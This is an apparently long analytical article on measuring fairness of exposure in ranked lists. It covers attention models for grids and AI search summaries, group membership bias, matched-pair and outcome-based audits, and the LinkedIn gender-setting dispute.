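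The position-based model also counts a glance and a two-minute read as one look each, and a standard swap experiment averages over all users and searches, although attention may vary among them. Still, operators can estimate the attention distribution far better than outsiders can, at least for the positions they have tested. To call it known, they would need evidence beyond their click logs that looking depends only on position, that trust has little effect on clicks, and that looks at different positions last about equally long.

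## Does attention depend only on position?

Most exposure metrics give each position a fixed weight. The third profile in a list counts the same whether it shows a man or a woman, with or without a red badge, and with or without an AI-written summary above it. The exposure formula allows different weights for each page, but the usual ways of estimating weights average over these differences, so the estimates may not fit any particular page.

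### Grids, carousels and maps

Many services arrange results in rows and columns, and eye-tracking studies differ on how people read them. Some found an F-shape, with most looks at the top left, while others found that people favor the middle of the screen. In image search, attention fell more slowly than in a list, and people often skipped whole rows.

Raj and Ekstrand (2023), in *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems*, tested how much this matters for fairness scores. They again used book recommendations from four algorithms, grouped by the author's gender. They scored the same recommendations as a vertical list and as a five-column grid, with each row continuing where the last one ended. They adapted both geometric attention and the cascade model to grids in two ways. In the row-skipping version, users skip a row with a set probability, 50% by default. In the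 slower-decay version, each new row multiplies the weights by a constant, 1.9 by default. If attention otherwise halves with each item, the first book in a new row gets 95% as much attention as the book before it.

AWRF scores, which measure the distance between exposure and target, changed with the grid version, but the four algorithms kept the same order. Switching between the geometric and cascade models did change the order. Expected exposure loss, which compares each group's exposure with what an ideal ranker would give it, changed much more, especially with row-skipping. Raj and Ekstrand rearranged the recommendations to make them fair as a list. When these were laid out in a grid, AWRF scores stayed fairly stable under geometric attention, but expected-exposure scores could change with the browsing model. The study assumed the browsing models and didn't measure how anyone read the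 grids, so its results can't show which scores were right.

Screen width also matters. Suppose ten engineers appear in two rows of five, with women at ranks 1, 8, 9 and 10. If a phone fits three columns and the site cuts off the rest, ranks 4, 5, 9 and 10 disappear, and women hold two of the six visible places. If the site instead moves the extra profiles to new rows, all ten remain. Raj and Ekstrand tried widths from ten columns down to three and found that the two methods moved the scores in different directions. An auditor who tests a site only on a laptop could miss a shortfall that exists only on phones.

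Grids also weaken conclusions that assume attention never rises further down the ranking. With a row multiplier of 1.2 and attention that falls by 10% per item, both within the ranges that Raj and Ekstrand list, the first item in a new row gets 8% more attention than the item before it. An auditor could instead assume that attention falls from left to right along each row and from top to bottom down each column, which fits an F-shape. Women at ranks 5, 8, 9 and 10 then still get at most 40% of the exposure, as they do in a list. But the 40% limit no longer holds if people favor the middle. For example, women get 44% if the middle column gets half the attention and the other items share the rest equally.

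Carousels, where each row is a separate ranking for one category, are harder still. Raj and Ekstrand left them out because nobody had a usable model of how people browse them. A map has no order of positions, so an auditor can't even calculate a top-k share without inventing one.

### AI summaries above the results

Google places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results of many searches. The best measurement of its effect on clicks is a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 desktop users in the United States, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed the overview and moved the results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google's normal page. (The rest got Google's conversational AI Mode, which many of them abandoned or bypassed.)

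About 42% of searches triggered an overview. In those searches, people clicked to outside websites 0.38 times per search with the overview and 0.61 times without it, so the overview reduced clicks by 38%. A June revision puts the reduction at 39.8%, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The two groups behaved alike in searches that didn't trigger an overview and in searches where it appeared lower on the page. But Google decides which searches get the lower placement, so these may be different kinds of search.

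For overviews at the top of the page, Agarwal and Sen also counted clicks at each position:

| Position of the result | Clicks per 100 searches with the overview | Clicks per 100 searches without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 23 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |

Clicks fell by about half or more at every position in the table, but their distribution across positions barely changed. The first result got about 38% of all clicks to outside websites both with and without the overview. The second got 33% as many clicks as the first with the overview and 39% as many without it, a difference that rounding could explain.

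Other evidence on clicks is less direct. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a result on 8% of pages with an overview and 15% of pages without one. That comparison can't separate the effect of the overview from the effect of the kind of search that triggers it. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) found a substantial relative drop in search traffic to English Wikipedia, but a total for one website doesn't show which positions lost clicks.

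Clicks may also fall without any change in where people look. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) recorded the gaze of 36 people on copies of Google pages with an overview above the results. People engaged significantly more with the overview than with the results, but they still concentrated on the top left of the page and read the results as earlier studies had described. Every page had an overview, so the study compared its findings with that earlier research rather than with a control group.

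An attention curve from before AI summaries may therefore still be usable for dividing attention among the results on one page. But it is out of date as an estimate of the total attention those results get, which matters when an auditor adds up exposure over many searches. Suppose women get 60% of the exposure in one common search and 20% in another, an average of 40%. If an AI summary now halves the attention to the results of the first search only, women's share of the total falls to 33%, although neither ranking has changed.

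The experiment doesn't show why people clicked less. Removing the overview also moved the results up the screen, and in the eye-tracking study only 44% of the page was visible without scrolling. If people clicked less partly because the results were further down the page, a large advertisement or a map could have a similar effect.

### Results that stand out

A result can also attract attention because it looks different from the others. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Effect of Outliers in Fair Ranking* (2021), Sarvi, Heuss and colleagues used webcams to track the eyes of 40 students and staff as they looked at mock search pages. On a page of similar phones, people looked mostly at the top. In another version, the third phone had a higher price, more details and coloured sales tags. People looked more at that phone and the area around it, and less at the top of the list. The study used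 only one shopping page of each kind, so the size of the effect could be specific to those pages.

In a later experiment with more variations, *Understanding Visual Saliency of Outlier Items in Product Search*, Sarvi, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025) made products stand out by their image, price or discount tag, at several positions. People looked at these products for longer, whatever their position. They also noticed the neighbouring products sooner, so a conspicuous item doesn't simply take attention from its neighbours, and items further away may lose more attention.

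The clearest test of fixed weights comes from *On the Impact of Outlier Bias on User Clicks* (2023), which always put the same item at rank 4 and changed only the items around it. People engaged with the item more when it stood out. A metric that gives rank 4 a fixed weight can't account for this difference.

Badges could therefore change a group's exposure without changing the order of the list. Suppose women are at ranks 5, 8, 9 and 10 and attention falls by 10% at each rank, which gives them 30% of the exposure. If a badge quadruples the attention to the woman at rank 8, women's share rises to 43%, above the 40% limit that holds when attention never increases down the list. If the man at rank 3 has the badge instead, women's share falls to 22%.

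Operators can reduce the problem by changing what they display. The 2021 study by Sarvi and colleagues proposes a ranker that moves conspicuous items out of the top ten. On data from scholarly search, where papers stood out by their number of citations, it removed about 81% of them while maintaining the quality of the results. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* proposes a ranker that avoids displaying lists whose attention distribution is unknown. Both methods make the page fit the attention model. An outside auditor can't change the page, but can count how many badges each group gets and report this alongside the exposure figures.

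### When users pass over one group

Users may also treat people differently because of their group. Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2023) call this group membership bias in *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness*. In their model, an item's appeal to users who look at it is its true relevance multiplied by β, which is 1 for one group and less than 1 for the group that users undervalue. If recruiters undervalue women and β is 0.6, a woman whose profile deserves a click from half of the recruiters who look at it gets one from only 30%.

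In the model, the bias affects users' judgement, but it could also affect how long they look. Clicks alone can't show which is happening.

Suppose four equally qualified candidates appear in the order man, woman, woman, man, and the positions have weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Men and women each get 50% of the exposure, so the metric shows no gap. But if recruiters spend only 60% as long on a woman's profile as on a man's in the same position, women get 37.5% of the actual attention.

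The ranker can make this worse. If clicks follow the same pattern and the operator uses them to estimate merit, the women will appear 60% as relevant as the men, even after a perfect correction for position. A merit-based metric will then favor the order man, woman, man, woman, which gives women two thirds as much exposure as men. Women's share of the actual attention falls to 29%. Vardasbi and colleagues describe the same swap in their own example.

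They also simulated the bias on data sets that included films, scholarly papers and scores from an Indian engineering entrance exam. On the seven data sets they report in detail, a β of 0.6 reduced the undervalued group's target exposure, relative to the other group's, to 60–77% of its correct level. The effect on search quality varied more. The quality score, nDCG, which would have been 1 without the bias, stayed above 0.99 for films but fell to 0.78 on one set of web searches.

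These simulations show what would happen if users were biased, but they don't measure how biased users are. Vardasbi and colleagues cite user studies as evidence that the bias exists, including one in which people rated search results for a career more highly when the results matched stereotypes. They also cite the hiring experiment in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, which found that employers' persistent gender preferences can limit what fair ranking achieves.

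An operator can't measure β by swapping results, because moving a profile doesn't change the candidate's group. Fewer clicks could mean users are biased or the candidates are less relevant. Vardasbi and colleagues therefore assume that both groups have the same distribution of true relevance across a pool of similar searches, and choose the β that makes the two distributions match. When the true value was 0.6, their estimates on the seven data sets ranged from 0.55 to 0.65. Correcting for the bias brought the relative target exposure to between 90% and 96% of its correct level. But estimates from single searches made the rankings worse than no correction. Pooling searches didn't improve the ranking in two cases where the undervalued group really was much less relevant on average.

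This assumption would be hard to defend in a hiring dispute, since anyone who thinks women get fewer clicks because they are less qualified will reject it. Researchers can avoid the assumption by testing recruiters with matched pairs of fictional profiles and measuring how long they spend on each.

### The ranker, its users, or both?

In the example with four candidates, the first ranking treats men and women equally, but the recruiters don't. The ranking would therefore pass a test of the ranker alone but fail a test of the ranker together with its users. Vardasbi and colleagues describe a similar distinction between treatment-based fairness, which concerns exposure, and impact-based fairness, which concerns results such as clicks.

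One argument for testing the ranker alone is that the operator doesn't cause the recruiters' prejudice. To give women half of the actual attention, the operator would have to give them 62.5% of the exposure, which means ranking them above equally qualified men because of their gender. The combined result also depends on who uses the site, so the same software could pass with one company's recruiters and fail with another's.

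A combined test can also miss a biased ranker. Suppose the ranker puts the two women at the bottom, below equally qualified men, and they get 30% of the exposure. If recruiters who want to hire more women spend more than twice as long on the women's profiles as on the men's, the women could get half of the attention, and the ranker would pass the test.

One reason to judge the combined result is that candidates lose the same attention whoever is at fault. Besides setting the order, the operator decides whether recruiters see names and photographs before they open a profile, who gets a badge, and how many profiles fit on a screen. It can also see patterns across thousands of recruiters that no single employer would notice. And if it trains the ranker on clicks, it builds the recruiters' bias into the ranking and shares responsibility for it.

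Attention isn't always welcome, so anyone who judges the combined result also has to decide which result counts. In *Signed Exposure*, Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026) used a survey of 2,499 dating-app users to model contact from other people's AI agents. Women were less willing to receive it on average. If agents gave both groups equal attention by contacting the most willing 10% of each, women would still get about 1.7 times as many unwanted contacts per person as men.

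The arguments about hurting candidates and about hidden ranker bias both seem right, so an audit should report the two parts of the attention gap separately where it can. After the swap in the four-candidate example, women are about 21 points short of half the attention. Ten of those points come from their positions and the other 11 from how recruiters treat women in those positions. The operator should answer for all of the first part, and for as much of the second as it could remove by changing the page. An outsider who sees only the list can estimate the first part, given an attention model, but can't detect the second.

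## Which audits can find unequal treatment without an attention model?

Matched pairs, such as two profiles identical except for the names James and Emily, let an auditor test for unequal treatment without knowing how recruiters read the list. If the Emily version ranks lower across many profiles, the ranker is responding to the name or to something inferred from it.

An attention model is needed only to estimate the size of the harm. Suppose James's copy of the profile ranks third and Emily's ranks sixth. If attention falls by 10% at each position, Emily's copy gets 27% less attention than James's. If attention halves at each position, her copy gets 88% less. If recruiters read every profile with equal care, both copies get the same attention. Her copy doesn't get more attention than his in any of these cases.

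A single pair proves little, because even a ranker that ignores names has to put one profile first. It might break ties by upload time, for example. The auditor therefore uploads the two copies in random order, repeats the test with many different profiles and counts how often each name ranks higher. If names make no difference, each has an even chance of ranking higher in any pair. With 20 pairs, there would then be only about a 4% chance of either name ranking higher in 15 or more.

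Counting how often each name ranks higher works well when the gaps are consistent. If Emily's copies ranked one place higher in 60% of pairs and 20 places lower in the other 40%, the names would still seem to matter, but which name had the advantage overall would again depend on how much attention users pay to each position.

The method comes from tests of employers, in which researchers send out résumés that differ only in the trait being tested and compare the callbacks. To avoid deceiving employers, as those tests do, Kessler, Low and Sullivan had them rate résumés they knew to be hypothetical, in return for matches with real job seekers (*Incentivized Resume Rating*, 2019). Fake profiles on a hiring site can also deceive real recruiters, who may waste time on them.

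### Résumé search sites

Chen and colleagues used matched résumés and statistical comparisons of real candidates in their 2018 audit of Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder. Sapiezynski and colleagues report that the two matched résumés ranked next to each other, as one would expect from a ranker that ignores gender. But a ranker that gave men a tiny bonus could also put the résumés side by side, with the man's always first, so an auditor should check which résumé ranks higher as well as how far apart they are.

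The other evidence comes from search results covering about 855,000 candidates. Chen and colleagues used twelve regressions to test whether men ranked higher than women with similar visible features, such as experience, education and how well their job title matched the search. For each site, they analyzed the top 100 and top 1,000 results, first with all candidates and then with a matched subset. Men ranked higher in all twelve regressions, and the difference was statistically significant in eleven.

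The differences were small. In the regressions, a woman similar to a man at rank 50 would rank between about half a place and two and a half places below him. Chen and colleagues describe the effect size as essentially the same in every model, although the largest estimate is about six times the smallest.

To build the matched subset, they grouped candidates into broad bands, such as one to five years of experience, and compared men and women in the same bands. Requiring exact matches would have kept fewer than 1% of candidates. On CareerBuilder, men in the top 1,000 had an average rank of 210 and women 248, but among matched candidates the averages were 290 and 291. So nearly all of the raw gap went away once the comparison was between similar people in the same job and city. (Part of it may simply have come from women appearing in longer lists.)

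The Indeed results show how an audit without an attention model can still depend on an assumption about how much each position matters. Among matched candidates in the top 1,000, women had a slightly better average rank than men (481 against 484), yet the regression showed an advantage for men. The regression used the logarithm of rank, which makes a move from 1 to 2 count as much as a move from 500 to 1,000. It also controlled for a few features that the matching left out, so the logarithm may not fully explain the difference. Still, anyone who averages ranks has to decide how much a place at the top is worth compared with one further down.

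The results from the matched résumés and the regressions are consistent. The ranker could ignore gender but reward something more common among men that the regressions didn't capture, such as certain phrases in a résumé. Or it could penalise women directly, but by so little that two matched résumés would still be adjacent near the top of a list. The regressions can't distinguish these explanations, but an auditor could by testing many matched pairs and recording which résumé ranked higher in each.

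### Identical posts on Bluesky

Auditors can sometimes find pairs instead of creating them. On the social network Bluesky, anyone can publish a custom feed, an independently run ranking of posts that other users can follow. In *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) recorded the top 50 posts in 1,366 of these feeds about every ten minutes from February to April 2026. They looked for sets of posts with identical text by different authors, published within two hours of each other and no more than seven days old, and found 64,853 sets across 250 feeds. Most of the duplicates were news and sports headlines, fan hashtags and greetings.

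In 33% of the sets, one copy made the top 50 and another didn't. Much of the difference was associated with the author's history on that feed. Wang and Singhal scored each copy as 1 divided by its rank, or 0 if it was missing. For the same text, authors whose posts the feed had not returned before, as far as the logs showed, scored 0.061 lower, which is about the score a copy gets for ranking 16th.

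That score includes an attention model, in which second place is worth half as much as first, but the direct comparison doesn't use one. In 6,768 sets that paired a new author with one the feed had returned before, the new author's copy ranked higher 16% of the time. Popularity doesn't explain this well, because new authors still ranked lower in 74% of the 746 comparisons in which they had more followers.

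Another possible explanation is that feeds suppress whichever duplicate arrives later. Controlling for arrival order reduced the penalty only from 0.061 to 0.049. Wang and Singhal also tested 304 features of the posts, such as whether they included an image, and found no significant association with the gap.

The study shows that identical text gets unequal placement, which is more than most outside audits can show, but it doesn't establish that being new is the cause. Nobody assigned the texts to authors at random, and most of the feeds' algorithms are secret. Copies could also differ in their moderation status or their place in a conversation. A more serious problem is that an author's history partly reflects how the same feed ranked that author earlier. If a feed accepts posts only from approved accounts, everyone else will look like a new author and keep getting worse placement, even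 though the feed never uses anyone's history.

Even a real penalty for newcomers might be defensible as protection against spam. It would be the kind of discrimination most hiring audits are meant to find only if it fell more heavily on a group such as women or an ethnic minority, which this study didn't test.

### How many observations does an audit have?

The 64,853 sets are not independent, because two posts that stay in a feed for hours can form a new set every ten minutes. Wang and Singhal allowed for this in their margins of error. When they treated only sets with different texts as independent, the p-value for the newcomer penalty was 0.003. It rose to 0.024 when they also allowed for repeated authors and feeds, so the finding is still statistically significant but looks less certain.

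Ibrahim and Girmay show how treating repeated measurements of the same accounts as independent can distort a significance test. They recorded the view counts of political TikTok videos every hour and compared views per follower for the two sides of the Israel/Palestine topic. The gap had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰ when they counted every hourly record as a separate observation, but 0.81 when they gave each account a single value.

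A video's total views barely change in an hour, so each additional hourly record adds almost no information. Ibrahim and Girmay calculated that 173,050 hourly records on the three topics held about as much information as 960 independent videos, and the videos came from only a few dozen accounts. They also shuffled the political labels among accounts at random, so that any difference between the sides was due to chance. They still found a significant gap 95% of the time with the hourly analysis, compared with 4% with the account-level analysis.

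The typical pro-Palestinian account also had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel account and posted mostly in Arabic. The typical pro-Israel video was 128 hours old when tracking began, while the typical pro-Palestinian one was less than an hour old. Collecting more records of the same accounts can't remove these differences.

Choosing too large a unit of analysis can hide a real effect. Ibrahim and Girmay summarised each account by its median video, which might barely have moved if TikTok had demoted only a minority of the account's videos. To check for this, they also analysed individual videos, allowing for several coming from the same account, and again found no significant gap. With so few accounts, they could rule out only large effects. One side's accounts could still have outperformed the other side's in about 70% of pairings without the study detecting it.

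Repeated checks of the same matched pairs can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose an auditor submits ten pairs of profiles, identical except that one is a man's and the other a woman's, and compares their ranks every hour for 30 days, making 7,200 comparisons. If the man's profile ranks higher in seven pairs at every check, it ranks higher in 5,040 of the comparisons, which looks like overwhelming evidence of unequal treatment. But the auditor has tested only ten pairs, and ten coin tosses produce a split at least as uneven as seven to three about a third of the time.

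### The LinkedIn feed dispute

In November 2025, women on LinkedIn began changing the gender on their profiles to see whether more people would see their posts. The reports in the table come from Hinchliffe (2025), in *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?*, Sifted's *What women ‘bro-coding’ their LinkedIn profiles says about Europe’s tech industry* (2025) and TechCrunch's *OK, what’s going on with LinkedIn’s algo?*

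| User | Change | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy Ferguson | Used a man's name for 24 hours | Impressions up 818% on the previous seven days | Hinchliffe |
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | People reached up 220% | Hinchliffe |
| Chelsea Ranger | Gender setting; kept her name, pronouns and photo | Impressions up 914% in two weeks | Sifted |
| Marilynn Joyner | Gender setting | Impressions up 238% within a day | TechCrunch |
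| Cass Cooper | Switched to male | Visibility fell | Hinchliffe |
| Several men | Switched to female | Some saw a drop, others little or no change | Sifted |

Cooper attributed the fall to now appearing as a Black man. Some users changed several things at once. The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* describes a viral post by a user who had changed her pronouns and reworded her posts, so her result can't separate the effect of gender from that of writing style.

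LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, Sakshi Jain, replied that the company's systems don't use age, race or gender to decide how visible a post is. According to Social Media Today, Jain added that LinkedIn's teams had tested some of the users' comparisons and found that gender and pronouns had not influenced distribution. A spokesperson told Sifted that the company also checks for gender disparities across millions of posts.

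Large jumps in views can easily happen by chance. Suppose 100 users each post once a day, and each post has a 90% chance of getting 500 views and a 10% chance of getting 5,000. All 100 users change their gender on the same day, and this has no effect on how the feed ranks their posts. About ten of them will have a big post that day, and for roughly five of those, views will be up 900% on the previous week's average. About 47 users will see views fall by more than half, because they had a big post the week before but not that day. If users whose views jump are more likely to write about it, the public reports will be mostly of increases.

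Timing can add to this. Joyner and another user, Kamales Lardi, both made the switch after noticing their visibility decline. People who try something after a decline tend to see an improvement, whatever they try. Posts about the experiment may also have been unusually popular while the topic was in the news.

Some users' reach fell after they switched their gender setting to male, which counts against the idea that switching always raises reach. Cases where someone changed only the setting are more informative than those with a new name or photo, because viewers can't react to a setting they don't see. The pattern might have been decent evidence if many such users had announced their plans in advance and then reported every result, but nobody knows how many tried it and saw no change.

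### Why "gender is not an input" doesn't settle exposure

LinkedIn can inspect its own software, so its statement about inputs deserves more weight than users' screenshots. Hinchliffe thinks the statement is probably true, and the experts TechCrunch consulted also doubted that explicit sexism was the cause. The company's report of its own tests is harder to assess because, without the number of posts and the margin of error, an outsider can't tell whether those tests would have caught a 10% gap.

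A feed that never uses gender can still give women less exposure. Suppose five men and five women each publish an equally good post, and the feed ranks posts by people in senior jobs first. Three of the men and two of the women are senior. If the top five posts get 80% of the attention, and gender makes no difference to the order within each half, women get 44% of the attention on average, though they wrote half the posts. Changing a woman's gender setting would not move her post, because the feed ranks by job seniority.

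LinkedIn uses information of this kind. RecurPost's *What LinkedIn has published about how the feed ranks posts* collects the company's statements about its signals, which include the author's experience and skills and other people's engagement with a post. Hinchliffe notes that men would benefit from signals such as position and network if they already have an advantage in business. Whether that makes the feed unfair depends on the target share and on whether a senior job is a good reason to put a post first.

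Users' preferences can affect rankings through engagement. On 9 November 2026, LinkedIn described Profile Relevance, a model that finds posts by people a member doesn't follow. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* that the model uses a language model to turn profiles and posts into lists of numbers that software can compare. According to Makhana Mornings' *LinkedIn’s AI can find posts beyond your network* (2026), a post is eligible for Profile Relevance only after someone unconnected to the author has liked, commented on or shared it.

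A small prejudice among viewers could therefore affect who qualifies. Suppose 20 unconnected people see a post, and each has a 5% chance of reacting if the author is a man and a 4% chance if the author is a woman. The software applies the same rule to both posts, but the man's qualifies 64% of the time and the woman's 56%.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 people's algorithmic and chronological Twitter feeds, captured at the same moment, using data from February 2023. Comparing the same person's two feeds keeps constant whom that person follows. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the algorithm than left-leaning ones did, but this advantage disappeared once the analysis controlled for posting style, verification status and attention from Elon Musk, who owned the company.

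The study therefore gives no sign that the algorithm rewarded right-leaning politics directly. Left-leaning accounts still reached fewer people. The controls help to explain this gap, but if Musk gave certain accounts attention because of their politics, controlling for that attention removes part of what a critic would want to measure.

### Which experiment would decide?

To find out whether the gender setting affects reach on LinkedIn, outside researchers could recruit women who post regularly and randomly choose half of them to switch it to male. The other half would change an irrelevant setting, in case editing a profile itself affects reach. Everyone would keep the same name and photo, post on an agreed schedule and say nothing about the experiment. The researchers would then compare how much post views changed in the two groups, counting each woman once.

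A small version of this study could quickly test whether the effect is as large as the viral posts suggest, but it would probably miss a modest bias. If a person's views over two weeks often rise or fall by a factor of up to 2.7 for unrelated reasons (a standard deviation of 1 on a logarithmic scale), about 15 women in each group would give a good chance of detecting a tripling of views. Under the same assumption, detecting a 20% increase would take about 470 in each group.

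LinkedIn could run a more precise test by having the ranker score each post in a large sample twice for the same viewer, changing only the author's gender setting, name and pronouns, and comparing the two ranks. This is the matched-pair design without fake profiles, and it would also detect any effect of a language model inferring gender from names. It wouldn't capture how viewers' reactions to the post later feed back into its score. To measure that, the company would have to randomise what viewers see, for instance by hiding authors' names and photos from some of them.

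None of these experiments would show whether women get their target share of exposure.

Neither LinkedIn nor its critics seem to have published a randomised test. Social Media Today reported that LinkedIn promised better auditing for fair competition when it overhauled the feed in March 2026, and a users' petition, *Calling for Fair Visibility for All on LinkedIn*, asks for an independent audit. For *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025), outside researchers sent their analysis code to LinkedIn, which ran it on records of 70 million feed rankings and returned totals with random noise added to protect members' privacy. They examined how well the feed represented 18 industries but didn't compare men with women.

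## Can data on outcomes replace an attention model?

An operator often knows what happened to the people it ranked, such as who got a message, a connection or a job. If men ranked just below women regularly do better than those women, the ranker seems to have put them in the wrong order. Economists call this comparison an outcome test. It can show that one group has to meet a higher standard to get the same rank, but not how much exposure a group gets. The test needs no attention model as long as a person's position doesn't affect the outcome.

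### From loans to ranked lists

In 1957, the economist Gary Becker introduced the outcome test for decisions such as lending. If Black borrowers repay loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally reliable Black applicants.

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives an example where this reasoning fails. A bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time and those in the other 64%, because more of the first group are far above the cut-off. The bank applies the same standard to both groups, yet the test suggests that it holds the first to a higher one. This problem, known as infra-marginality, arises because the averages include everyone who got a loan, while only the borrowers who barely qualified show what the standard was.

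Gaebler and Goel infer discrimination only if the group that repays more often gets loans less often. They prove that this inference is correct if a group's share of applicants steadily rises, or steadily falls, as the chance of repayment increases. Their test is for yes-or-no decisions, but a ranked list has no single cut-off.

Roth and colleagues compare people at different ranks instead. In their model, an unbiased ranker sorts candidates by expected outcome, given everything it knows about them. Take all the lists with the same arrangement of men and women, for example a man first, then two women, then a man. For any two ranks a and b, with a above b, an unbiased ranker must satisfy

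average outcome at rank a − average outcome at rank b ≥ 0.

The proof works by swapping two people in a ranking. Suppose that in lists with a woman at rank 2 and a man at rank 3, the women get 0.10 messages on average and the men get 0.12. The ranker is meant to maximise the sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by a weight for its rank. Swapping the two people in each of these lists would increase the sum by (w₂ − w₃) × 0.02 per list. This is a gain whenever the weights fall with rank, so an unbiased ranker would not have produced the original order. The weights affect only the size of the gain, so the auditor doesn't need to know their values.

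The auditor can also limit the test to neighbouring ranks. If people at rank 1 do at least as well as those at rank 2, and those at rank 2 do at least as well as those at rank 3, then people at rank 1 do at least as well as those at rank 3.

### What can pass the test

These inequalities are all that an auditor can test with only outcomes and group labels by rank. To prove this, Roth and colleagues suppose that a site's data satisfy all of them. The auditor doesn't know what information the ranker had about each candidate. The ranker may have had only the average outcome in the data for the candidate's place in that arrangement. These averages never increase down the list, so an unbiased ranker with this information could have produced the same lists, and the auditor can't rule out that the ranker is unbiased.

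The test can miss a small bias because the higher-ranked candidate is usually somewhat better anyway. Suppose ten candidates have expected outcomes spread at random between 0 and 0.20, so that neighbours differ by about 0.018 on average. If the ranker deducts 0.01 from every woman's score, men ranked directly above women will still do better than those women, by about 0.008 on average, and the ranker will pass. With 100 candidates, neighbours differ by only about 0.002, so the women would do better than the men directly above them, and the test could detect the same deduction.

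Even an extremely biased ranker can satisfy the inequality on lists of two. If each list has one man and one woman, and both groups do equally well on average, a ranker that always puts the man first will have equal average outcomes at the two ranks, which the inequality allows.

A ranker can also pass the outcome test while using nothing except gender. Suppose 12% of men and 8% of women get a message, and the ranker puts all the men first in random order and then all the women in random order. Neighbours of the same gender do equally well on average, and the last man does better on average than the first woman. By the definition that Roth and colleagues use, this ranker is unbiased, because it sorts people by expected outcome given the information it uses. A matched-pair test would catch it, because that test detects any response to the group label, while the outcome test detects only a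 double standard.

A ranker that applies the same standard to every group can still fail the test if the auditor chooses an outcome that the ranker wasn't designed to predict. For example, a ranker built to find people who will accept a job may look biased when the auditor counts messages.

### When position affects the outcome

Suppose men at the upper of two ranks get 0.10 messages on average and the women directly below them get 0.08. The ranker passes if we compare these averages directly. But if the upper position itself raises the number of messages by half, the women would have got 0.12 there. The correct comparison is then 0.10 against 0.12, which the ranker fails.

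If the position effect is γ, meaning that the upper position multiplies outcomes by 1 + γ, the auditor has to multiply the lower person's outcome by 1 + γ before comparing the two. In the example, the result changes once γ exceeds 25%. Measuring γ normally requires an experiment that randomises the order of results.

To correct an outcome test for position, an auditor needs only the total effect of position on the outcome being tested, not a full attention distribution. The auditor doesn't have to separate the effect of users looking at higher-ranked results more from the effect of users trusting them more. But an experiment that measures clicks may give the wrong correction factor for messages or job offers.

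Even without an experiment, uncorrected outcome data can show that a ranking fails a fairness test. If the lower-ranked group already has better outcomes, moving its members up could widen the gap but not narrow it, provided that a higher position never reduces anyone's outcomes. A ranking that passes on the uncorrected data, however, might still fail once the effect of position is taken into account.

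Comparing neighbours from the same group can sometimes put an upper limit on the position effect. Suppose that when men hold both of these adjacent ranks, those in the upper rank average 0.10 messages and those in the lower rank average 0.09. If the ranker orders men correctly among themselves, the upper position can raise outcomes by at most about 11%. The women's corrected average would then be at most 0.089, so the ranker would still pass. This works only if position affects men and women equally, which the usual correction also assumes.

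### The InstaJobs validation

LinkedIn's InstaJobs system notified members about newly posted jobs. It scored each member on how likely they were to apply and how likely their application was to get the recruiter's attention, then notified everyone above a threshold. For each of about 193,000 jobs, Roth and colleagues sorted the notified members by score and kept the top 11. This gave ten comparisons between neighbouring ranks.

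Eleven places can hold men and women in 2,048 arrangements, so the researchers grouped lists only by the genders at the two ranks they were comparing. They acknowledge that this could make the test less sensitive.

At all ten ranks, men directly below women had better outcomes than those women, and eight of the differences were statistically significant. A joint test of the ten comparisons gave a p-value of 0.00042. Men directly above women also had better outcomes, as expected from their higher rank. The results suggest that InstaJobs underrated men relative to women.

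InstaJobs had no position effects because it didn't display a ranked list of candidates. The researchers built the lists afterwards from the scores, so a member's place in them could not have changed who applied or whom a recruiter noticed.

The researchers also had the scores themselves, which auditors usually lack. Men did better than women with the same score, which agrees with the result from the ranked lists. This is good evidence that the test can detect a real difference in standards when position doesn't matter. The researchers didn't try the correction on a list that people read from top to bottom, where a wrong estimate of the position effect could reverse the result.

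Roth and colleagues used the logarithmic discount to calculate the best score that any order of a job's candidates could have achieved, then divided the job's outcomes by that score. This changed how much each job counted in the averages, but not which of two neighbours did better.

### Other tests that operators use

Operators have three other tests that use outcomes. None of them measures whether a group gets its target share of exposure.

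| Test | Data it needs | What counts as bias | What it assumes about attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome test for ranked lists | Outcomes and group labels by rank | One group has to meet a higher standard for the same rank | Position doesn't affect outcomes, or the auditor knows by how much |
| Equal outcomes at equal scores | The ranker's scores, outcomes and group labels | The ranker underrates one group | Members of both groups with the same score get equal attention on average |
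| Pairwise fairness | Scores, group labels, and clicks on random pairs in random order | The ranker is worse at recognising what users want when it comes from one group | Nothing about rank, because the order is random |
| Inequality in A/B tests | Each user's outcomes under two randomly assigned versions | A change makes outcomes more unequal | Nothing, because the outcomes already include the effects of attention |

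### Equal outcomes at equal scores

LinkedIn tests for predictive parity by default when its software allocates scarce opportunities, according to *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023). A score meets this condition if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. If men and women with a score of 0.3 go on to have different average outcomes, the score doesn't mean the same thing for both groups.

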